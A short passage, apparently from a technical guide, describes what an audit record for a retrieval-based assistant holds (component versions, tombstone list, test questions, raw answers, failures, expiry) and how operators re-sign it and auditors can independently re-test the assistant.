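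The record should include the versions of the index, embedding model, language model and tombstone list, along with the test questions, raw answers and any failures. It should also state when it expires, for example at the next full sync, restore or model change. The operator can then rerun the tests and sign a new record that refers to the old one. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the operator's word can draw a fresh sample of questions and ask the assistant directly.
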